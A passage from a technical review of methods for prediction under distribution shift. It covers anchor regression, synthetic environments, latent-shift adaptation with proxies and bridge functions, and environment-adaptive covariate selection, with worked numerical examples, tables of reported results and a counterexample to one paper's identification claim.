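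Another test, on classifying land cover from satellite data, shows why the first condition matters. When trained outside Africa and tested in Africa, the method was 66.1% accurate using location and 62.5% accurate using climate variables. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to the information that climate contains about the land cover itself.

### Repeated observations of one individual

Some datasets have no information about environments but show which records belong to the same person. *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness* (Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen, 2017) uses this information to train image classifiers. The method groups images that share both a class and a person, and penalises the variance of the prediction or the loss within each group. If the classifier makes different predictions for two photographs of the same person wearing glasses, the difference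 must come from something like lighting or image quality, which the classifier should ignore. The method needs the person's identity for only a small fraction of the images.

In one of Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen's examples, photographs of people with glasses had lower image quality in training than those of people without, and the test set reversed this. A standard neural network misclassified 2% of new images like those in training and 65% of the reversed set. They report that their penalty substantially improved accuracy under changes in image quality, brightness and colour.

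The penalty protects against shifts that change the image but not the person or the class. In the running example, however, a shift in A changes both X and Y. If X varied between records of the same patient with the same Y, the penalty would push b towards 0, which would not protect against a shift in A.

### Synthetic environments from a single distribution

In *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (October 2026) propose a method that needs neither environments nor repeated observations. It assumes a structural model, which in the linear case is again Y = β'X + ξ, but now with ξ independent of the causal prediction β'X. The causal predictor's average squared error then doesn't depend on the value it predicts, as it does for many other predictors.

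The method creates synthetic environments by giving records different weights according to their predicted value. For example, it can keep only the records whose prediction is below some threshold t. The causal predictor has the same average error in every such environment. To measure how far another predictor departs from this, the method calculates

D(t) = E[R(b)² 1(b'X ≤ t)] − E[R(b)²] P(b'X ≤ t)

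where 1(·) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The penalty T(b) is the average of D(t)² when t is drawn from the distribution of the predictions. It is called a Cramér–von Mises penalty because it has the form of a classical measure of the distance between two distributions. Training then minimises

E[R(b)²] + λT(b)

Suppose the average squared error is 1 for the lower half of the predictions and 3 for the upper half, so the overall average is 2. D(t) then falls from 0 to −0.5 at the median and returns to 0 at the top, and its average square is 1/12. Because T is often this small, useful values of λ can be in the thousands or higher and are not comparable with those of anchor regression.

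### Protection against a different class of shifts

Like the anchor regression objective, this objective equals a worst-case error, but for different shifts. Yang and colleagues prove that it is the largest expected squared error over reweightings of the data by predicted value, minus a penalty that grows with the size of the reweighting. Some of these reweightings use negative weights and so do not correspond to real populations. For large λ, the objective may therefore only be an upper bound on the penalized worst-case error over reweightings that do.

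Reweighting changes how often each kind of patient occurs but leaves the relation between X and Y unchanged. The guarantee would cover a hospital that sees more high-risk patients if the distribution of outcomes among patients with the same X stayed the same. A shift in A usually changes that distribution. In the running example, raising the second moment of A from 1 to 6 changes the slope of Y on X from 0.5 to 0.86, which no reweighting by predicted value can do. The method therefore cannot replace anchor regression when the anchor is missing.

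It can protect against further shifts if it recovers the causal coefficients as λ grows, but that requires an orthogonality condition. Every predictor whose average error is constant across its predictions must be uncorrelated with ξ. For such a predictor,

E[R(b)²] = E[((β − b)'X)²] + Var(ξ)

because the cross term vanishes, so the causal predictor has the lowest error among them. A hidden confounder can violate the condition by making some other predictor both constant in its error and correlated with ξ. One distribution cannot show whether this has happened. Yang and colleagues provide a statistical test of whether a predictor's error is constant, but passing it does not show that the predictor is causal.

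If X and Y are jointly Gaussian, the penalty has no effect. The least squares residual is then independent of X, so its average square is the same at every predicted value and T is zero. Least squares also minimizes the ordinary error, so it is the solution for every λ. In the running example with Gaussian variables, the method returns b = 0.5 however large λ is, and the error at m = 6 remains 2.75. Similarly, as noted earlier, higher moments can reveal the reliability of a single proxy only if the data are not Gaussian.

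### A comparison under a weak anchor

Yang and colleagues compared their method with anchor regression and DRIG in a simulated system:

X₁ = noise, Y = 2X₁ + noise, X₂ = 0.5Y + 0.3A + noise

A takes the values −1, 0 and 1 with equal probability. The noise in Y and X₂ has two separate peaks, which makes it far from Gaussian. The causal coefficients are 2 for X₁ and 0 for X₂. In the test data, A stays at zero but X₂ depends on Y differently. In one case, the effect has the opposite sign and twice the size. The table gives averages over 100 simulated datasets.

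| Method | Worst-case error | Distance from causal coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 13.85 | 0.856 |
| DRIG | 12.68 | 0.802 |
| Anchor regression | 6.56 | 0.370 |
| Synthetic environments, A not used | 4.22 | 0.053 |
| Synthetic environments within each value of A | 4.11 | 0.035 |
| DRIG and synthetic environments combined | 4.11 | 0.035 |
| Causal coefficients | 4.01 | 0 |

For each method, the researchers chose the penalty weight that gave the lowest average worst-case error on the test data. A real user could not do this oracle tuning, and the table therefore shows the best each method could achieve over the values tried.

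The anchor accounts for only about 1.4% of the variance of X₂. With unlimited data, anchor regression would still approach the causal coefficients as λ grows, because 0.3A enters the residual only through X₂. The simulation's equations imply that λ = 1,000 would bring the estimates within 0.05 of the causal coefficients. The larger distance in the table must therefore come from sampling error or from the range of λ tried.

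The test shifts also fall outside both kinds of worst-case guarantee, because they change the relation between X and Y without changing A. The new method does well because it recovers the causal coefficients, but this recovery depends on the shape of the noise. With Gaussian noise of the same variances and no anchor, the method would return the least squares coefficients. Protection against shifts also makes predictions less accurate under training conditions. In a version of the simulation without A, the error under those conditions was 4.01 for the new method and 2.86 for least squares.

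The method worked less well with a neural network in a nonlinear system. The largest average error over three shifts fell from 5.01 with ordinary training to 2.30 at the best λ tried, compared with about 1 for the causal function. That λ was at least ten times the values that brought the network closest to the causal function. Yang and colleagues have no rule for choosing λ from the training data.

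### Synthetic and real environments in gene data

Yang and colleagues also predicted the activity of one gene from nine others, in a different type of human cell than Kostin and colleagues used. They varied the number of gene-suppression experiments in the training data and tested on 50 experiments that suppressed genes other than these ten. The table gives the error on the worst of the 50 test experiments, averaged over 20 random selections of training data, again with oracle tuning.

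| Experiments in training | Least squares | Anchor regression | DRIG | Synthetic environments | DRIG and synthetic combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.113 | – | – | 0.741 | – |
| 1 | 1.113 | 1.042 | 0.993 | 0.731 | 0.721 |
| 3 | 1.033 | 0.875 | 0.776 | 0.730 | 0.678 |
| 5 | 0.939 | 0.784 | 0.705 | 0.731 | 0.671 |
| 10 | 0.821 | 0.755 | 0.688 | 0.729 | 0.677 |

When the training data included no experiments, synthetic environments reduced the worst-case error by a third. Adding experiments barely improved this method, and DRIG was better when there were five or more. Combining the two methods gave the lowest error whenever the training data included at least one experiment.

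The size of the gains partly reflects the choice of test data. The researchers tested on the 50 experiments where least squares, trained only on untreated cells, had the largest errors, which favours any method that departs from least squares. When no experiments were available in training, the best λ was the largest one tried in every selection, so the range may have been too narrow.

DRIG outperformed least squares on unseen experiments here but did worse than least squares in Kostin and colleagues' test. Here it had up to ten training experiments instead of one, and a tuned penalty instead of a fixed one. More varied training shifts may also have left fewer directions unseen, even though no test experiment suppressed a gene suppressed in training.

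## Methods that use proxies or unlabelled data at deployment

Anchor regression fixes its coefficients before deployment to limit the worst error over a set of shifts. A hospital that adopts a model, however, usually has records of its own patients, but not their outcomes. Domain adaptation methods use such unlabelled records, and sometimes proxies, to find the best predictor for a single domain, meaning a population with its own distribution, such as one hospital or region.

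In the running example, X and Y are both A plus noise of variance 1. Suppose the variance of X rises from 2 in training to 7 in the new hospital. If only A has changed, its variance has risen from 1 to 6. The invariant coefficient is the increase in the covariance of X and Y per unit increase in the variance of X, and a user can estimate it from a noisy proxy in the training data. Here it is 1, so the increase of 5 in the variance of X raises the covariance from 1 to 6, and the best coefficient is 6/7. The errors for three values of m, the second moment of A, are as follows.

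| Predictor | m = 1 | m = 6 | m = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1.50 | 2.75 | 6.25 |
| Anchor regression, λ = 5 | 1.76 | 1.86 | 2.14 |
| Adapted to the new variance of X | 1.50 | 1.86 | 1.95 |

The adapted predictor is the best linear one at every m, and the user doesn't have to choose λ. But the adaptation only works if A caused the change. If the noise in X had risen from variance 1 to 6 instead, X would also have variance 7, but the best coefficient would be 1/7. The adapted predictor would then have an error of 5.43, about twice the least-squares error of 2.75.

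With Gaussian variables, X has the same distribution in both cases, so no method can distinguish them using unlabelled inputs alone. *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?* (Jhawar and Wang, 2026) proves a general version of this limit. In one of its examples, two deployments have the same distribution of inputs. In the first, keeping the original model gives an error of 0.56 and adapting it gives 0.25. In the second, keeping it gives 0.21 and adapting it gives 0.53. If both deployments are equally likely, any rule that uses only the inputs makes the wrong choice at least half the time.

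Adapting to a small batch can do harm even when the type of shift is known. Jhawar and Wang study a classifier for two equally common classes, centred at −2 and 2 with standard deviation 1. If the whole population shifts, moving the decision threshold to the batch mean helps only when the shift is larger than about √5/√n, where n is the batch size. That is 0.22 for 100 patients and 0.71 for 10. If the mean has risen only because one class has become more common, moving the threshold makes the predictions worse even with unlimited data.

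### Latent shift and the standard corrections

Adaptation therefore needs an assumption about what has changed. Covariate shift means that the distribution of X changes but the distribution of Y given X stays the same. Label shift means that the distribution of Y changes but the distribution of X given Y stays the same. Latent shift means that the distribution of an unobserved variable changes but the distribution of everything else given that variable stays the same. Papers on latent shift call this variable U. It plays the role of A but can be a category instead of a number.

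For example, let U be 1 for patients in financial hardship and 0 for others. W is 1 if a patient reports a low income, X is 1 if the patient is in poor health now, and Y is 1 if the patient is in poor health five years later. W is independent of X and Y given U.

| Probability | U = 0 | U = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a low income (W = 1) | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Poor health now (X = 1) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Poor health later, if X = 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
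| Poor health later, if X = 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Hardship affects 20% of patients in the training data and 50% in the new hospital. The correct predictions change because a patient with a given X is now more likely to be in hardship.

| Predicted probability of poor health later | X = 0 | X = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training prediction, kept under covariate shift | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Label-shift correction | 0.45 | 0.85 |
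| Correct in the new hospital | 0.18 | 0.62 |

Someone who assumes covariate shift keeps the training predictions, which are too low. Someone who assumes label shift attributes the entire rise in the share of patients with X = 1, from 32% to 50%, to a higher frequency of Y = 1. They estimate that frequency at 65%, but it actually rose from 24% to 40%. The resulting predictions are further from the truth than the original ones. Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*, derive the errors of both corrections under latent shift and show that they remain however much data the user has.

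### Recovering the new mix of U

A proxy makes the right correction possible. Suppose for now that P(W|U), the distribution of W for each value of U, is known. In the new hospital, 45% of patients report a low income. If q is the share in hardship, then

0.45 = 0.7q + 0.2(1 − q)

so q is 0.5. With more categories, this becomes a matrix equation. The matrix P(W|U) has rows (0.7, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.8), and its inverse has rows (1.6, −0.4) and (−0.6, 1.4). Multiplying the first row of the inverse by the observed shares gives 1.6 × 0.45 − 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.5.

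The same inverse recovers what U does in the training data. For patients with X = 1:

- The share in hardship is 0.5.
- The share with both W = 1 and Y = 1 is 0.275, and the share with W = 0 and Y = 1 is 0.225. The share with both U = 1 and Y = 1 is therefore 1.6 × 0.275 − 0.4 × 0.225 = 0.35.
- Dividing 0.35 by 0.5 gives 0.7, the probability of poor health later for patients in hardship. The same steps give 0.3 for the others.

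The last step is to reweight. Hardship is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times as common as in training, and its absence is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times as common. Among patients with X = 1, the two groups were equally large in training, so they are now in the ratio 2.5 to 0.625, or 4 to 1. The new prediction is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, which is correct. In general, with p for training and q for the new domain,

q(y|x) ∝ Σ p(y|x, u) p(u|x) q(u)/p(u)

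where the sum is over the values of U.

In practice P(W|U) is unknown, because a proxy's reliability cannot be estimated from that proxy alone. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues solve this with another recorded variable, the concept C, through which X has all of its effect on Y. For instance, X might be raw medical data and C a doctor's summary of them. Among patients with the same C, X, W and Y are independent given U. They are therefore three separate measurements of U, which is generally enough to identify their error rates, as it was for Egami and Shin's three labels. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues compute P(W|U) from the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the joint frequencies of X, W and Y. This requires, among other conditions, that Y have a different distribution for each value of U.

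The method needs X, Y, W and C in training but only X in the new domain. Once P(X|U) is known, X can replace W in estimating the new mix. In the example, half of the new patients have X = 1, and solving 0.5 = 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) again gives q = 0.5.

In a simulation where the share with U = 1 rose from 10% to 90%, the method reduced the typical error in the predicted probabilities from 0.19 to 0.06. For continuous inputs, the researchers fitted a neural network with the assumed causal structure. Without adaptation, the model ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 69% of the time. Adaptation raised this to 81%, compared with 92% for a model trained on labelled data from the new domain. Correcting for covariate shift lowered it to 33%, which is worse than guessing.

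In *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders*, Prashant, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) remove the need for the concept variable. They assume that for each value of U, some inputs make that value almost certain. The distribution of W at those inputs is then close to its distribution given that value of U. The example above doesn't meet this condition, because even patients with X = 1 have only a 50% chance of being in hardship. Prashant and colleagues argue that the condition is more plausible when X has many informative components.

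They tested the method on US census records by hiding a known variable. When they hid disability status and people with a disability went from 5% of the data to 95%, the method predicted employment with 70.9% accuracy, compared with 67.0% for ordinary training. When they hid a person's state instead, the method raised accuracy in predicting long commutes from 55.2% to 65.8%, but the proxy in that test was artificial.

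### Bridge functions and completeness

A user who wants only predictions does not have to recover U. It is enough to find a bridge function h(x, w), whose average over W for a given U equals the expected outcome for that x and U. In the example, for X = 1, this means

0.7 h(1, 1) + 0.3 h(1, 0) = 0.7

0.2 h(1, 1) + 0.8 h(1, 0) = 0.3

The solution is h(1, 1) = 0.94 and h(1, 0) = 0.14. Because the equations hold for each value of U, they hold for any mix of values. In the new hospital, 60% of patients with X = 1 report a low income, so the prediction is 0.6 × 0.94 + 0.4 × 0.14 = 0.62. The values of h are not probabilities, so they can be negative, as h(0, 0) = −0.06 is.

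An ordinary regression of Y on X and W does not give a bridge function. In training, the probability of later poor health is 0.61 for patients with X = 1 and W = 1, and 0.41 for patients with X = 1 and W = 0. Averaging these probabilities over the new patients gives 0.53. The regression fits the training hospital, but its coefficients depend on how common hardship is there.

Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues (2024), in *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation*, show how to find h without observing U. A single training hospital gives only one equation for each x, with two unknowns. A second training hospital gives another. Suppose that hardship affects 80% of its patients. Among those with X = 1, the share reporting a low income is then 0.671 and the share in poor health later is 0.676, compared with 0.450 and 0.500 in the first hospital. The two hospitals are two points on a line with slope

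(0.676 − 0.500)/(0.671 − 0.450) ≈ 0.8

and intercept 0.14. At the new hospital's 0.6, the line gives 0.62.

The bridge function also resolves the ambiguity in the running example. If W is A plus measurement noise, its average given A is A, which is also the expected outcome. So h(x, w) = w is a bridge function, and the user can find it with the two-stage regression that Liu and colleagues describe, using a second proxy. The prediction in the new hospital is the average of W given X there. Regressing W on X gives a coefficient of 6/7 if A's variance rose to 6, and 1/7 if the noise in X rose instead. Each coefficient is correct for its case, even though X has the same distribution in both.

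These methods rely on completeness for a bridge function to transfer to a new domain. Completeness means that any change in the distribution of U also changes the distribution of the relevant proxy. *Doubly Robust Proxy Causal Learning with Neural Mean Embeddings* (2026) states the condition for causal inference: no function of U, except zero, may have a conditional mean of zero at every value of the relevant proxy. For categorical variables, a matrix such as P(W|U) must have linearly independent columns. The training domains must also differ enough in their mix of U, since two hospitals with the same mix would give only one point, which does not determine a line. Completeness alone doesn't guarantee that a bridge function exists.

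Tsai and colleagues give two methods, one that uses a concept variable and one that uses several training domains. Neither requires knowing how many values U has, but both need measurements of the proxy in the new domain.

| Method | Recorded in training | Recorded in the new domain | Unobserved variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alabdulmohsin and colleagues | X, Y, W, C | X | Discrete, number of values known |
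| Prashant and colleagues | X, Y, W | X | Discrete, nearly certain for some inputs |
| Tsai and colleagues, with concepts | X, Y, W, C | X, W, C | Discrete or continuous |
| Tsai and colleagues, several domains | X, Y, W in each | X, W | Discrete, no more values than domains |

If U is continuous, no finite number of training domains is enough in general, because some function of U can average to zero in every training domain but not in a new one. The error may still be small if the relation between U and the outcome is smooth.

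Tsai and colleagues tested both methods on chest X-rays, changing how often each sex had a normal result. They used the patient's age as the proxy and the radiologist's report as the concept. The method with concepts recovered much of the accuracy of a model trained on the new domain. The method with several domains failed. U was 1 for 10% of patients in one training domain and 20% in the other, and Tsai and colleagues think the failure may be due to too few or too similar domains and too little data.

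The line in the example shows why similar domains are a problem. If hardship affected 30% of patients in the second hospital instead of 80%, the two points would be at 0.450 and 0.516, and the user would have to extrapolate to 0.6. Even without sampling error in W, the same uncertainty about Y would make the prediction's standard error about 3.5 times as large.

### Values of U that the proxy cannot tell apart

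Completeness fails if two values of U give the proxy W the same distribution. Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues (2026), in *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies*, call such a proxy imperfect. They group the values of U into classes, with two values in the same class exactly when they give W the same distribution. One of their examples is an expert who rates the quality of drones but cannot distinguish between some of the manufacturers.

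Let P_j(W) be the distribution of W in class j, and let π_j(x, e) be the share of class j among cases with input x in domain e. Then

P(W|x, e) = Σ π_j(x, e) P_j(W)

where the sum is over the classes. The cross-domain rank condition concerns the matrix Π(x), which has a row of shares for each training domain and a column for each class. Its rank must equal the number of classes, so there must be at least as many training domains as classes, with sufficiently different mixes. The condition does not require the domains to distinguish between values within a class, so Rahiminasab and colleagues describe it as weaker than completeness.

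Their proof has three steps:

- They assume compatibility, which means that some set of numbers g_j(x), one for each class, reproduces the average outcome in every training domain: E[Y|x, e] = Σ π_j(x, e) g_j(x). If the distributions P_j are also linearly independent, there is a function h(x, w) whose average in each class j is g_j(x). It fits every training domain.
- Several functions may fit. The difference between any two of them averages to zero in every training domain.
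- By the rank condition, the class shares in the new domain are a linear combination of those in the training domains. The difference therefore averages to zero in the new domain too, and all the functions give the same prediction there.

### A counterexample to the identification claim

The proof shows that the functions agree in the new domain, but not that their common prediction is correct. Leaving out X for simplicity, suppose U has three values and the proxy cannot distinguish the second from the third.

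| Value of U | Probability that W = 1 | Average outcome | Share in domain 1 | Share in domain 2 | Share in new domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

There are two classes, with shares of 0.8 and 0.2 in domain 1 and 0.4 and 0.6 in domain 2, so the rank condition holds. The probability that W = 1 is 0.30 in domain 1 and 0.50 in domain 2, and the average outcome is 0.20 in domain 1 and 0.40 in domain 2. The only function h(W) whose average equals the average outcome in both domains has h(1) = 0.9 and h(0) = −0.1. In the new domain, W = 1 has probability 0.50, as in domain 2, so the predicted average outcome is 0.40. The actual average is 0.04 + 0.03 + 0.45 = 0.52.

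If the new domain had the same mix as domain 2, the recorded data would be identical and 0.40 would be correct. So the data do not determine the answer, even though every assumption of the theorem holds.

Rahiminasab and colleagues write that compatibility excludes cases in which the outcome varies within a class, but their definition covers only the training domains. When there are as many training domains as classes, the rank condition makes Π(x) invertible, so some g_j(x) always fit. To exclude the counterexample, compatibility must also hold in the new domain with the same g_j(x), which means that the average outcome for a given x in each class must not change. This is true if all values of U in a class have the same expected outcome, or if their relative frequencies stay the same.

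Extra training domains provide a partial check. If a third domain had a different balance between the second and third values, it would usually not lie on the line through the other two. But if the balance changes only in the new domain, the recorded data do not show it.

### Querying proxies and labels in the new domain

Rahiminasab and colleagues also developed an algorithm for cases where proxies are expensive, such as expert judgements. It queries proxies where its estimate of how W depends on X and the domain is most uncertain. In the experiments, two of every five queried examples also came with the outcome, and the algorithm used these labels to adjust the bridge function, so its success does not show that it can adapt from unlabelled data alone.

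The first dataset has Y = (2U − 1)X, with U between 0 and 1 and X independent of U. The table gives mean squared errors. Few-shot training fits a neural network to the training data and the few labelled examples from the new domain. The oracle has access to all the candidate examples from that domain. The last row gives the error, calculated from the simulation's equations, of a predictor that keeps the average coefficient of the two training domains.

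| Method | Smallest shift | Largest shift |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot training | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Tsai and colleagues' proxy method | 0.11 | 1.09 |
| Active querying | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Oracle | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| No adaptation (calculated) | 0.06 | 1.02 |

At the largest shift, active querying nearly halved the error relative to few-shot training, while the earlier proxy method did no better than not adapting at all. At the smallest shift, few-shot training was slightly better than active querying, and a well-estimated predictor without adaptation would have done better than both.

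The earlier method failed because of the proxy, which is sin(8πU) plus noise. The proxy has the same distribution at U = 0.1, 0.35, 0.6 and 0.85, although the outcomes are −0.8X, −0.3X, 0.2X and 0.7X. The average of U also rises from about 0.34 in training to 0.8 at the largest shift, which changes the relative frequencies of the values of U within each class, as in the counterexample. The rank condition cannot hold either, because there are infinitely many classes and only two training domains. The experiment therefore tests the algorithm outside the conditions of its theorem, and the labels probably account for much of the improvement.

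On all five datasets, active querying had the lowest error of any method except the oracle at the largest shift. Two of the datasets take their inputs and division into domains from real records, one from a clinical trial with premature infants and the other from the US census, but the researchers simulated the confounder, the proxy and the outcome. On the census data, active querying had an error of 0.132 at the largest shift, compared with 0.150 for the earlier proxy method and 0.128 for the oracle.

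### When to use a proxy as an input

All these methods assume that the relation between U and the proxy stays the same. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, study what to do when it may not, in the simpler setting where the proxy is one of the model's inputs. In their example, the outcome has an observed cause X and an unobserved cause U, and W depends on both:

Y = U + X + noise, W = U − X + noise

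All variances are 1. W does not cause Y, so a method that uses only causal inputs would leave it out. Zuo and Wang consider three types of shift: a change in the mean of U, extra noise in X, and extra noise in W. The table shows the errors of least squares predictors trained on data without any shift. The last row adds a fourth case, extra noise in U.

| Change in the new domain | Using X only | Using X and W |
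|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| Mean of U rises by 2 | 6.00 | 2.50 |
| Variance of X rises by 4 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| Noise variance of W rises by 4 | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| Variance of U rises by 4 | 6.00 | 2.50 |

Including W helps except when W itself becomes much noisier. If β is the coefficient of W, and the mean of U differs from its training mean by d, then for the three types of shift, leaving W out is better exactly when

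Var(W) − Var(X) > (2 + (2 − β)d²)/β

Here β is 0.5, so if the mean of U does not change, the user should drop W once Var(W) exceeds Var(X) by more than 4. The user can estimate both variances from unlabelled data.

Zuo and Wang generalise this into a method called environment-adaptive covariate selection. It first fits a predictor for each subset of the inputs, using all the training data. It then learns from many training environments how each predictor's error depends on summaries of the inputs, such as variances and correlations. In a new environment, it computes the same summaries from unlabelled data and uses them to choose a predictor or a weighted average of several. The user doesn't need to know which inputs are causes, but some training environments must include shifts that make the proxy unreliable.

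In the last two rows of the table, extra noise in W and extra noise in U have the same effect on the distribution of X and W, but W should be dropped in one case and kept in the other. As in Jhawar and Wang's theorem, neither this method nor any other rule based on unlabelled inputs can be right in both cases.

Zuo and Wang tested the method on hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., treating each day as an environment. Its mean squared error was 33.8, compared with 35.1 for both least squares and anchor regression. Cross-validation always chose λ = 0 for anchor regression. A method that keeps only inputs with an invariant relation to the outcome found none and had an error of 47.4. A more flexible model, in which every coefficient can vary with the summaries, had the lowest error, 30.4.

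That flexibility is risky when a new environment is unlike any in training. One test predicted income from census data, treating each state as an environment. When the flexible model and covariate selection learned the summaries from the data, they were about equally accurate and only slightly better than least squares. With fixed summaries, the flexible model's average error nearly doubled, mainly because Alaska's summaries were far outside the training range. The model's error for Alaska was 24.1, compared with 0.89 for covariate selection and 0.78 for least squares.
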